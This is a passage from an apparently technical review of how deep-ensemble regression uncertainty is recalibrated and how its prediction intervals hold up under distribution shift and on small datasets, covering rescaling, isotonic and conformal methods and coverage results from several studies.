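This is lowest when s² equals the average of zᵢ². If that average is 2.25, the typical error is 1.5 times the stated standard deviation, so every interval should be 1.5 times as wide. This rescaling doesn't change the predicted means or the order of inputs from most to least certain.

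That order can be useful even when the scale is wrong. When Jordahn and colleagues predicted the zero-point vibrational energy of molecules, training with the plain Gaussian loss gave an NLL of −4.81 after rescaling, compared with −4.15 for a single variance shared by all molecules.

Squaring the errors makes s sensitive to outliers. Among 100 predictions that are otherwise perfectly calibrated, one error of 20 standard deviations raises s² from 1 to about 5, which more than doubles the width of every interval. With the factor that gives the best NLL, the 90% intervals then cover more than 90% of the outcomes.

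A single factor also can't correct errors that differ between inputs. Suppose half of the shipments travel on each of two routes, and every member correctly predicts a variance of 4 on both. The disagreement between members is 0 on the first route and 2 on the second. The pooled variances are then 4 and 6, while the expected squared errors of the pooled mean are 4 and 2. The best single factor multiplies both variances by two-thirds. The resulting 90% intervals contain 82% of arrivals on the first route and 98% on the second, so the overall coverage is 90% even though the coverage on each route is wrong.

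### Adding a noise variance

An MSE ensemble's variance contains only the disagreement between its members, so the correction should add the noise variance rather than rescale. Suppose the noise variance is 4 everywhere, and the disagreement is 0.01 for one group of shipments and 1 for another group of the same size. The expected squared errors are then about 4.01 and 5. Rescaling would multiply both variances by about 203, giving 2.03 for the first group and 203 for the second. Adding 4 to both variances gives 4.01 and 5, which match the expected squared errors.

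To find the constant c in σ² + c, one can try a range of values and keep the one with the lowest held-out NLL. Fitting aσ² + c instead both scales the variance and adds a constant, with only two numbers to estimate. A positive constant also protects against members that agree by chance, since no variance can fall below c, but it can't correct intervals that are already too wide.

### Isotonic recalibration

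Neither correction changes the Gaussian shape, so neither could fully correct the biomass ensemble, which needed narrower 68% intervals but wider 95% ones. Isotonic recalibration can make a different correction at each probability level:

1. For each held-out example, calculate uᵢ = Fᵢ(yᵢ), the probability that the pooled forecast gave to values no larger than the target.
2. For each level p, find the share of held-out examples with uᵢ ≤ p, and fit a curve R(p) to these shares that never decreases.
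3. Replace each new forecast F(y) with R(F(y)).

Suppose 12% of held-out arrivals fall below the forecast's 5% quantile, and 5% fall below its 1% quantile. The corrected 5% quantile is then the old 1% quantile, which moves the lower end of a 90% interval from μ − 1.645σ to μ − 2.33σ. The method corrects the upper end separately, so it can also handle skewed errors.

The curve needs more data than a single factor does. With 50 held-out examples, only two or three would normally fall below the 5% quantile, so the estimate there would be poor. The curve is also the same for every input, so it can't fix the problem of the two routes.

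### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but it comes with a guarantee about coverage. *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2025) shows how closely it is related to recalibration, since one conformal method uses the same quantity F(y) as the isotonic procedure. A simpler version suits a deep ensemble:

1. Train and pool the ensemble without using n held-out examples.
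2. For each held-out example, calculate the score |yᵢ − μᵢ|/σᵢ.
3. Add +∞ to the list of scores and sort it. For coverage of at least 1 − α, let q be the kth smallest value, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, use the interval μ ± qσ.

*Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) gives this rule and explains that dividing by a local estimate of scale is meant to make coverage more even across inputs. For 90% intervals and 99 held-out shipments, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 2.1, a forecast with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 2 days gives an interval from 5.8 to 14.2 days.

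The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new shipment is like the 99 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the target. With nine held-out shipments, k is 9 and q is the largest score. With eight, k is still 9 because 8.1 rounds up, and the ninth value in the list is +∞. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least nine held-out shipments, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

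*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends on the held-out and new examples being exchangeable, not on the model being correct. The errors therefore don't have to be Gaussian, and the predicted variances don't have to be accurate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines exchangeable data as data whose joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. A new route or season can break this condition, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

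Exchangeability can also fail when examples come in groups. For example, a hundred shipments delayed by the same storm provide much less information than a hundred separate delays. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (Matlia, Moya and Lin, 2026) applies the method to ensembles that predict whole curves, such as a power system's response over time. Points on one curve depend on each other, so the proof treats each input and its complete curve as one example. It guarantees the share of points on a new curve that the intervals cover on average, but not that they cover the whole curve.

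The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over both possible held-out sets and inputs. With 99 held-out examples, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also vary between inputs, so the guarantee would allow 82% on one route and 98% on the other.

The overall scale of the ensemble's variances doesn't affect this method's intervals. Doubling every σ halves every score, and therefore q, so qσ stays the same and rescaling beforehand is pointless. The relative sizes of the variances still determine which inputs get wide intervals.

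### What correction achieves

In Yang and Yee's ensemble of two networks, rescaling reduced the average gap between stated and observed coverage from 7.6 to 3.4 percentage points and the ENCE from 0.206 to 0.159. They also report that rescaling greatly improved the larger ensembles, which had been much less well calibrated.

Yang and Yee conclude that the rescaled ensemble beat a Gaussian process, whose average coverage gap was 15.0 points. The comparison favours the ensemble because they did not rescale the Gaussian process. They argue that its training already minimises the NLL, but that training used no held-out data. The Gaussian process's intervals were too wide, so a scaling factor fitted on the validation set would probably have helped it too.

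*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) measured coverage directly, but for single networks rather than ensembles. On the Yacht dataset, 95% intervals from an uncorrected Laplace approximation contained 90.8% of test targets. Split conformal intervals contained 95.9% but were nearly twice as wide on average (3.87 versus 2.01). At the 90% level, the uncorrected intervals already covered 88.7% of targets, and the conformal ones 90.1%.

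### Does an ensemble still help after recalibration?

If a single network and an ensemble are both perfectly calibrated, the ensemble's remaining advantage is its more accurate mean. In the coverage example, a calibrated member has a variance of 4 and a calibrated ensemble has a variance of 3. The ensemble's 90% interval is 5.7 days wide instead of 6.6, and its expected NLL is lower by ½ log(4/3), or about 0.14. Without recalibration, the ensemble's pooled variance of 5 would reduce this gain to about 0.09.

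Rahaman and Thiery compared single networks with an ensemble on CIFAR-100 classification, after temperature scaling both. The single networks had an NLL of 1.07 and the ensemble had 0.770, so the ensemble gave the correct class about 35% more probability in the geometric mean. The ensemble's calibration error was slightly higher, at 3.4 against 2.1, so almost all of its advantage came from better predictions rather than better calibration.

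The benefit in regression is likely to vary more, because it depends on how much pooling the members reduces their error. A recalibrated ensemble's intervals are about 13% narrower than a recalibrated single network's if disagreement is a quarter of a member's expected squared error, as in the example, but only 2.5% narrower if it is a twentieth.

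## Do the intervals stay reliable on data unlike the training data?

Recalibration works when the held-out examples resemble the data the model is later used on. A company that opens a new route, or keeps using a model of summer deliveries through the winter, has no such examples. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Inputs far from the training data are called out of distribution.

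In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the target stays the same, for example, when the company starts sending heavier goods. In a conditional shift, that relation changes, so the same inputs lead to different targets, for example, when a port strike slows every route.

### What each part of the interval does beyond the data

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The outputs of such a network change linearly in any direction once the inputs are far enough from the data. The raw output that sets the noise variance therefore rises or falls steadily, and nothing in training determines which. For example, if this raw output is 4 at the longest recorded distance, the standard deviation there is about 2 days. If the raw output then falls by 1 per additional 100 km, the standard deviation is 0.56 days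 at 500 km beyond that distance and 0.05 days at 1,000 km beyond it. If it rises by 1 instead, the standard deviation at 1,000 km beyond is only 3.7 days.

The members' predicted means also follow straight lines. Their disagreement grows with distance from the training data and eventually dominates the interval if their slopes differ, but it adds nothing if they share the same slope, no matter how wrong that slope is. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) also say in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that disagreement reveals a new situation only when the members happen to extrapolate differently.

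In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared intervals on a toy problem with 20 training points drawn from the curve y = x³, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. They plotted the intervals from five networks trained on squared error, from a single mean-variance network with and without adversarial training, and from an ensemble of five such networks. They concluded that learning the variance improved the intervals and that the ensemble helped most far from the training data. However, they only plotted the intervals for this one curve and did not measure coverage.

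A rough calculation shows how much the ensemble members must disagree for the interval to include the true value. Suppose the data end at x = 4, where the curve has a height of 64 and a slope of 48. A network that continues at this slope predicts 160 at x = 6, but the true value is 216. The error of 56 is almost 19 times the noise standard deviation. For a 90% interval to reach the true value, the pooled standard deviation would have to be about 34, nearly all of it from disagreement between members. Their slopes would need a standard deviation of about 17 around their average of 48. Random starting weights may produce more or less variation than that, and we can't tell which from the training data.

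### Coverage, ranking and detection

Claims that a method "works under shift" can refer to three different tests:

- **Coverage:** whether 90% intervals still contain 90% of the targets.
- **Ranking:** whether errors are larger where the stated uncertainty is larger.
- **Detection:** whether the stated uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

If every predicted standard deviation is a third of the correct value, the ranking of predictions by uncertainty is unaffected, but the 90% intervals contain only 42% of Gaussian targets. An ensemble can also detect that air freight is unlike its training data and still badly underestimate its errors there. Because a method can pass one of these tests and fail another, Blørstad and colleagues assess calibration, sensitivity to shift and the ranking of errors separately.

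### Coverage on shifted images

The most detailed regression study of coverage under shift is *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023). It assembles 12 datasets, each of which involves predicting one number from a small image. Two have no shift and serve as baselines, four are versions of these with artificial shifts, and six are real datasets, mostly medical. The training sets contain between 6,592 and 20,614 images.

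All the methods used the same network design, and the ensembles had five members. Before testing, the study recalibrated each method on validation images from the same source as the training images. It widened or narrowed every interval by the same amount at each end, so that exactly 90% of the validation targets fell inside. The table gives the share of test targets inside the 90% intervals. "Constant width" is split conformal prediction around a single network trained on squared error.

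| Task and shift | One mean-variance network | Deep ensemble | MSE ensemble | Constant width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, no shift | 90.3% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Cell counts, trained on 50–150, tested on 1–200 | 54.4% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 55.4% |
| Chair angles, trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 62.3% | 61.7% | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 84.5% | 86.6% | 87.3% | 87.1% |
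| Heart volume, trained on contracted hearts, tested on filled ones | 73.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% | 60.3% |
| Brain tumour size, new scans | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Skin lesion size, Austria to Australia | 79.7% | 82.3% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| Cell nuclei in tissue, new hospitals | 58.9% | 54.9% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| Buildings from the air, US cities to rural Austria | 69.9% | 81.2% | 77.2% | 63.8% |

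Every method was almost perfectly calibrated without a shift but became overconfident with one, and none reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. When Gustafsson and colleagues increased an artificial shift in steps, coverage fell with each step. Intervals with stated probabilities of 80% and 95% behaved much the same.

The deep ensemble had the best coverage on the heart-volume, skin-lesion and building datasets, but its intervals still missed 18–20% of the targets, about twice as many as they should have.

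The intervals can fail almost completely outside the training range, as the chair angles show. If the test angles are spread evenly, two-thirds of them lie between 15° and 75°, and covering only those at the normal rate would give 60% coverage overall. The deep ensemble covered 61.7%, so it must have missed almost every angle outside the range. The same reasoning suggests that it covered about a quarter of the targets outside the range on the cell counts.

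The ensemble did worst on the tissue images, where the constant-width intervals did far better. On tissue like that in the training data, the ensemble's intervals had been wider on average than the constant-width ones (1,109 pixels, compared with 994). The most likely explanation is that the predicted noise variance became too small on tissue from the new hospitals, although less accurate predicted means may have contributed. Gustafsson and colleagues do not determine the cause. The single mean-variance network also failed on these images, so pooling several networks did not fix the problem.

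Because of that dataset, MSE ensembles had slightly better average coverage than deep ensembles across the six real datasets (79.8% against 78.6%). MSE ensembles had done poorly on familiar data without an allowance for noise, but here the recalibration step added one.

### Refusing to answer

Gustafsson and colleagues also let the models reject some images. One rule rejected images whose internal features it estimated to be rare among the training images. Another rejected images on which the ensemble's members disagreed strongly. Each rule's threshold accepted 95% of the validation images. The table shows the deep ensemble's coverage on the images it answered, with the share answered in brackets.

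| Task | No rejection | Rare features rejected | High disagreement rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, trained on 50–150 | 58.7% | 87.7% (54%) | 66.0% (75%) |
| Chair angles, trained on 15–75° | 61.7% | 90.5% (65%) | 75.2% (77%) |
| Heart volume | 79.6% | 79.8% (65%) | 76.3% (69%) |
| Buildings from the air | 81.2% | 84.7% (69%) | 83.8% (57%) |

On the artificial shifts, rejecting inputs with rare features almost restored the intended coverage and worked much better than rejecting inputs based on disagreement. On the heart images, the same method rejected 35% of the test set instead of the usual 5%, so it clearly detected the shift, but coverage on the remaining images hardly changed. Many images with familiar features must therefore have had intervals that were too narrow.

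Rejecting images on which the ensemble members disagreed reduced interval coverage on three of the six real datasets. A plausible reason is that this removes the images with the widest intervals and keeps those on which the members agree on a wrong answer.

### Engineering data with mild and severe shifts

Lawal and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark covers tables of engineering data. They compared 12 methods on seven datasets, with at most 3,000 training rows each, and asked for 95% intervals. Every method faced three situations:

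- **Familiar data:** a random split.
- **Mild shift:** training and test data cover the same range, but the test data lean towards one end of it.
- **Severe shift:** in five datasets, the test inputs lie beyond the training range, such as ships sailing faster than any in the training data. In another, jet engines develop a fault that the model has never seen. In the last, an air-quality sensor calibrated before December stays in use through the winter.

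The table gives average coverage for six of the methods. The last column is the average interval width under severe shift, as a share of the target's full range.

| Method | Familiar | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Variational network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
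| Gaussian process, conformal | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Decision trees, split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |

Under severe shift, four of the 11 methods that always give an interval had coverage of at least 60%, and the deep ensemble ranked fourth. The Gaussian processes covered more targets partly because their intervals were very wide. A statistical test on the interval score, which also penalises width, detected no consistent difference between the methods, but with only seven datasets it could easily have missed a real one.

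Under the mild shift, the deep ensemble's coverage averaged 91% overall but only 81% in the worst-covered subgroup of each dataset. In three of the datasets, the subgroups were defined by ranges of the shifted variable, so the gap partly reflects coverage dropping as inputs move away from most of the training data.

The methods differ partly because of how they extrapolate. In the Energy dataset, they had to predict the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the training data. In one run, the average heating load was 25.4 kWh/m². The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. Two tree-based methods repeated the value they had learned at the edge of the training data, 22.8. The Gaussian process turned back towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9. The ensemble had the best interval score on this dataset because heating load happened to keep rising with the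 amount of glass. But across all seven datasets, its mean predictions under severe shift were among the least accurate.

The ensemble did better at ranking its predictions by error. Under severe shift, the rank correlation between its interval widths and its actual errors had a median of 0.65 across the datasets, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Lawal and colleagues conclude that the members disagreed more where they were wrong, but not by enough to maintain coverage. Multiplying the widths by a factor fitted to labelled examples from the shifted data might therefore restore much of the coverage. Lawal and colleagues tested neither this nor a factor fitted to the original data.

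Tuning on data from the training distribution was little help under severe shift. Lawal and colleagues chose each method's settings on such data, then compared the results with those of default settings. Improvements in validation predicted improvements on new data from the same distribution and under the mild shift, but their correlation with improvements under severe shift was only 0.04.

### Shifts in time, place and chemistry

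The clearest example of a shift over time comes from the air-quality sensor. In the one run that Lawal and colleagues followed month by month, the deep ensemble's 95% intervals covered only 77–84% of the readings each month from December to March. Coverage was already low in December, the first month after the training period, so validation on earlier months did not reveal the problem. The relation between the sensor's signals and the pollution had changed, but a check for unusual inputs would have found little, because at most 1.6% of the winter inputs fell outside the earlier range on any one feature.

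*Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) provides related evidence from drug discovery, although it concerns class probabilities instead of intervals. It trained models on a drug company's earlier experiments and tested them on later ones. Deep ensembles and a Bayesian network were the best calibrated where the data had changed little, and deep ensembles did best where the data had changed more. But recalibrating the ensembles helped less when the test molecules differed more from the calibration molecules.

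In mapping, the data can shift from one place to another. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite observations, warns that an ensemble's spread measures disagreement between models, not the width of a prediction interval. Young and Keshav's forest ensemble came within about 5 percentage points of the intended coverage at two standard deviations, but its test areas were in the same region as its training areas. Gustafsson and colleagues' wealth estimates for new African countries came similarly close, with 86.6% coverage for 90% intervals. The much larger losses on aerial photographs came when models trained on cities were tested on countryside on another continent.

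In simulations of materials, disagreement can even shrink as errors grow. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks to predict the energies and forces of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They used several methods, including random initialisation, to produce sets of 100 predictions, and measured uncertainty only by the spread within each set. They used the networks to calculate how a crystal's energy changes as it is stretched or compressed, and how its atoms vibrate. Outside the training conditions, the spread often levelled off or fell while the errors increased.

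The disagreement between members may level off because the networks used the hyperbolic tangent instead of ReLU. This function flattens out for large inputs, and if most of the units have flattened out, each member's output barely changes, so the disagreement barely changes either. Chance agreement in a small ensemble can't be the reason, because the ensemble had 100 members. The networks had no noise output, so the study doesn't show how a full deep ensemble would behave.

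### The older record in classification

Deep ensembles earned their reputation for handling unfamiliar data mostly through classification studies published before 2023. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them letters. As they added networks to the ensemble, its predictions for letters became more uncertain, while Monte Carlo dropout remained confident about some of them. They found the same pattern with networks trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects. These experiments test whether a method detects unfamiliar inputs, since a letter has no correct class among the digits.

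Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested calibration on artificially corrupted images and other data. In Abe and colleagues' summary, ensembles gave less overconfident predictions than other methods on shifted data. A common explanation was that the members disagree more on unfamiliar images because the training data constrain their predictions less there.

Abe and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2022. They compared ensembles on familiar images and on several kinds of shifted ones, such as newly collected photographs of the same classes. The members disagreed more on the shifted images, but each member was also more uncertain on its own. When the comparison was limited to images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, they disagreed almost as much on familiar images as on shifted ones.

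Among single networks, performance on familiar images predicts performance on shifted ones quite well. Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles follow the same relationship, so a larger single network that matches an ensemble on familiar images should do about as well on shifted ones. They conclude that a suitable larger network can match the ensemble's gains, but agree that an ensemble improves on its own members and is a convenient way to get those gains.

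There are reasons not to extend this conclusion too far. Someone who already has a good network can train four more without searching for a larger design. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard, but they list diversity and calibration under distribution shift as an open research direction.

The argument about disagreement may also not apply to regression, where members that predict small noise variances can still predict very different means. None of the regression studies above compared an ensemble with a larger single network, so they don't show whether a larger network could replace the ensemble.

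### Why exact Bayesian averaging can fail too

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cautioned in 2017 that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to be robust to shift, so making ensembles approximate the Bayesian posterior more closely would not necessarily solve the problem. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) is about this limitation.

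In the linear shipment model, the records contain no information about the effect of extra weight, so the posterior for that effect is the same as the prior. If the prior is too narrow, exact averaging over the posterior is as overconfident about heavy shipments as an ensemble with small initial coefficients.

A wide prior causes the opposite problem. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 2 days per tonne and extra weight has no effect. A network with a penalty on large parameters learns an effect of zero and happens to be right. The exact posterior averages over effects drawn from the prior. In the linear model, positive and negative effects cancel in the mean, so the only error is that the interval is too wide.

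In a nonlinear model, positive and negative values of an effect need not cancel when averaged. If the model assumes that extra weight can cause a delay but never save time, it predicts a delay of max(0, 3w) days for three extra tonnes, where w is the effect per tonne. Exact averaging over the prior for w then predicts a delay of about 2.4 days, even though the extra weight causes none.

The same can happen when an image sensor is always dark in one corner during training. The posterior keeps random weights for those pixels, and these weights affect predictions when a new camera adds light there. A deep ensemble trained without a penalty has a similar weakness, because its members keep their random starting weights for inputs that never varied.

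### What conformal prediction needs to know about the shift

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage when the held-out and new examples are exchangeable, which a shift usually prevents. Lawal and colleagues credit Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) with a weighted version for covariate shifts. It gives each held-out example the weight

w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the original data

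and finds the quantile of the weighted scores. Examples that resemble the new data count for more. The new input receives a weight too, attached to a score of +∞ because its error is unknown.

Suppose the company holds out 99 shipments, 90 by road and 9 by sea, and future shipments will be half road and half sea. Taking the original shares as 90% and 10%, each road shipment has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each sea shipment has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the held-out weights add up to 95. A new sea shipment adds 5, which brings the total to 100 and puts 5% of it at +∞. A 90% interval is therefore finite. But if 90% of future shipments go by sea, the share at +∞ is 9%, and a 95% interval would have to be infinite, which in practice means the method abstains.

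The weights also reduce the amount of useful data. A common measure of the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 99 held-out shipments, this is about 36 if half of future shipments go by sea, and about 11 if 90% do.

The guarantee requires that the relation between inputs and targets stays the same, that the original data include every kind of input that will appear later, and that the user knows the weights. In practice, users estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs, for example with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

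Lawal and colleagues tested this method with tree-based intervals. Under the mild shift, it covered 95% of the targets for which it gave an interval, and 91% in the worst subgroup. But it abstained on 26% of the targets in the Concrete dataset, 54% in Energy and 76% in Yacht, where the effective samples were small. Errors in estimating the weights didn't explain the abstentions, because using the exact weights on the six datasets where they were known raised the average abstention rate from 26% to 28%.

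When the test inputs lay beyond the training range, the method abstained on 98% of them. Abstaining is reasonable there because none of the held-out errors are relevant. The few intervals it did give were not always reliable. On Concrete, it answered 3% of the cases, and its intervals contained the true value in 67% of those.

A conditional shift, in which the relation between inputs and outputs changes, is harder to notice because the inputs may look familiar. The method gave intervals for 32% of the cases in the winter sensor data and 63% of those from engines with a new fault, and these intervals contained the true value 95% and 97% of the time, respectively. But no theorem guaranteed those results, because reweighting old examples can't correct for a change in that relation.

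Exchangeability can fail even when new engines have the same fault. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on random rows, the training set contained other rows from the same engines, which made the calibration errors too small. Coverage on new engines was 2–6 percentage points lower than when they calibrated on whole engines held out from training.

Weights are unnecessary when labelled examples from the new situation are available. If the company records 19 arrivals on its new route and calibrates on those, 90% intervals for later shipments again have 90% coverage on average, as long as conditions stay the same. The intervals may be wide if the old predictions fit the new route poorly. With so few examples, the actual coverage varies from one set of 19 to another, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

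## Do deep ensembles work on small datasets?

Nineteen recorded arrivals are enough to recalibrate an existing model, but a new company might have to train one on only thirty. Few of the studies above used so little data, and theory doesn't settle what to expect. The networks' predictions should differ more when fewer examples constrain them, which widens the intervals. But the networks can also fit a few dozen targets almost exactly, and their predicted noise variances then shrink toward zero, which narrows the intervals.

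### Coverage from 30 to 500 examples

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods: a single mean-variance network, a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a variational network, SWAG and conformal prediction. They used one simulated dataset and four real ones, with between 30 and 500 training examples. For each training-set size, they drew 50 training sets from the same pool, trained every method from scratch on each, and tested it on a fixed 30% of the data. All the methods used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which have nearly 4,900 weights when there are eight inputs.

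The table shows the average share of test targets inside the 90% intervals. A dash means that the dataset was too small.

| Dataset | Method | n = 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Deep ensemble | 60% | 58% | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| | Dropout | 60% | 69% | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| Energy | Deep ensemble | 60% | 66% | 77% | 81% | – |
| | Dropout | 76% | 80% | 88% | 92% | – |
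| Concrete | Deep ensemble | 47% | 49% | 46% | 43% | 39% |
| | Dropout | 47% | 52% | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| Kin8nm | Deep ensemble | 39% | 42% | 48% | 57% | 69% |
| | Dropout | 33% | 41% | 52% | 69% | 85% |
| Yacht | Deep ensemble | 76% | 83% | 89% | – | – |
| | Dropout | 62% | 63% | 76% | – | – |

The ensemble came close to 90% coverage only on Yacht, with 100 examples. More data improved its coverage on Energy, Kin8nm and Yacht, made little difference on the simulated data and lowered coverage on Concrete. If the errors were Gaussian, 56% coverage would mean the stated standard deviations were about half as large as they should have been, and 39% would mean they were less than a third of the right size.

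### Where the width came from

The single mean-variance network's intervals contained 0.1% of the simulated targets when it was trained on 30 examples and only 4% with 500, because its predicted variance had collapsed. On the real datasets, they never contained more than about 20%. If the ensemble's members behaved the same way, nearly all the width of the pooled intervals came from disagreement among the members' predicted means.

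That would explain why more data didn't help on the simulated dataset. With more data, the members agree more and the intervals shrink, but the targets scatter as widely as before. The ensemble's average interval width fell from 0.64 to 0.44 between 30 and 500 examples, while dropout's rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Switching units off during training probably kept the dropout network from fitting every target exactly, so it could still learn a noise variance.

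The good result on Yacht also fits this explanation. The dataset records the drag on model hulls, which depends almost entirely on the hull's shape and speed. Because the data contain hardly any noise, losing its noise variance does the ensemble little harm.

This diagnosis is an inference. Zhan and colleagues trained the single network for 500 epochs, but they don't report how long they trained the ensemble or how many members it had. If they trained the members for less time, the variances may not have collapsed as far, and more of the width would have come from predicted noise. Reporting the average noise variance and the members' disagreement separately would have settled this. Because the single network trained for a fixed 500 epochs, we also can't tell whether stopping based on a held-out score would have prevented much of the collapse.

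The ensemble seems to have had a different problem on Kin8nm. Its average CRPS worsened from 0.466 with 100 examples to 0.537 with 500, while dropout's improved from 0.427 to 0.251. The size of the scores implies that the targets had a standard deviation of about 1, so a Gaussian forecast that ignores the inputs would score about 0.56. The ensemble trained on 500 examples was barely better than that. Its scores also varied widely between training sets, which suggests that some runs failed badly. Training on the Gaussian NLL can leave the mean poorly fitted, and that may have happened here, but the study doesn't investigate it.

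*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) compared dropout with an ensemble of ten networks that had no variance output, using 85 simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam for training. Dropout intervals extending two standard deviations either side of the mean should contain about 95% of test values, but they contained all of them. Chavare found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and concluded that deep ensembles should not be the automatic choice for such problems. The evidence is weak because the test followed only one point on the beam through five simulated crashes.

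### Which method wins depends on the dataset and its size

Zhan and colleagues used the CRPS to rank the methods. They modelled each score as a method's true average, plus an effect of the particular training set that all methods share, plus random variation whose size differs between methods. From this model they calculated the probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than the deep ensemble. Values near 1 favour dropout and values near 0 favour the ensemble:

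| Training examples | Simulated | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

On the simulated data, the ensemble was better with 30 examples and dropout was better with 50. On Energy, dropout was better with the smallest training set, but the ensemble was better by the time there were 200 examples. On Concrete, neither method was clearly better with 200 examples.

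Some of these near-certain differences are small. On Energy with 200 examples, the average CRPS was 0.090 for the ensemble and 0.095 for dropout, and the ensemble's coverage was worse (81% against 92%). The CRPS gap was much larger on Yacht with 100 examples (0.122 for the ensemble and 0.179 for dropout).

The probability of 1.00 also describes the average over many training sets, but a company has only one. On the simulated data with 50 examples, dropout's average lead was 0.015, about as large as the variation in either method's score from one training set to the next. Zhan and colleagues estimate that dropout would come out ahead only 72% of the time in a new comparison on a single training set. Raising that to 80% would take at least 200 examples.

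Even the averages are less certain than they look, because the 50 training sets overlap and all the results for a dataset use the same test examples. For example, two random sets of 500 from Concrete's pool of 721 share about 69% of their examples. The probabilities therefore describe these particular concrete samples better than concrete in general.

The choice of score matters more with little data. On the simulated data, the single network's NLL exceeded a million until Zhan and colleagues imposed a minimum standard deviation, so a few predicted variances near zero could change how the methods ranked by NLL. The CRPS was much steadier, but it often ranked the methods differently from the interval score, with a typical rank correlation between the two of 0.58 at 30 examples and 0.75 at 500.

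### The price of held-out data

Conformal prediction did much better on coverage, at least at first. Zhan and colleagues held out 20% of each training set to set the width of the 90% intervals, which covered the following shares of test targets:

| Dataset | n = 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 92% | 93% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Energy | 94% | 95% | 94% | 92% | – |
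| Kin8nm | 94% | 93% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Concrete | 93% | 93% | 86% | 75% | 59% |
| Yacht | 92% | 91% | 71% | – | – |

The fall to 59% on Concrete can't be due to chance. With 100 held-out examples, coverage should vary around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and 59% is an average over 50 training sets. The held-out examples must have differed systematically from the test examples. Zhan and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the real datasets before splitting them. Data files often list similar concrete mixes or yacht hulls together, so a test set taken from the end of the file would contain kinds unlike those in the training set. If that happened, the ensemble's poor coverage on Concrete is also partly due to distribution shift, not just scarce data.

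The conformal intervals had good coverage at small n because they were very wide. On the simulated data, their average width was 2.21 with 30 examples, over three times that of the ensemble's intervals, and 0.99 with 500. Very wide intervals can also maintain coverage despite a shift, which may be why the problem on Concrete and Yacht appeared only as the training sets grew.

Holding out a fifth of a small dataset leaves very few points for calibration. The next table gives the resulting uncertainty as standard deviations, assuming Gaussian errors for the rescaling factor and exchangeable data for the conformal intervals.

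| Examples | Left for training | Held out | Error in the rescaling factor | Variation in conformal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 29% | no finite 90% interval |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 22% | 8 points |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 16% | 6 points |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 11% | 5 points |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 7% | 3 points |

A guaranteed 90% interval needs at least nine held-out examples, so theory doesn't promise the 92–94% coverage that Zhan and colleagues observed with six.

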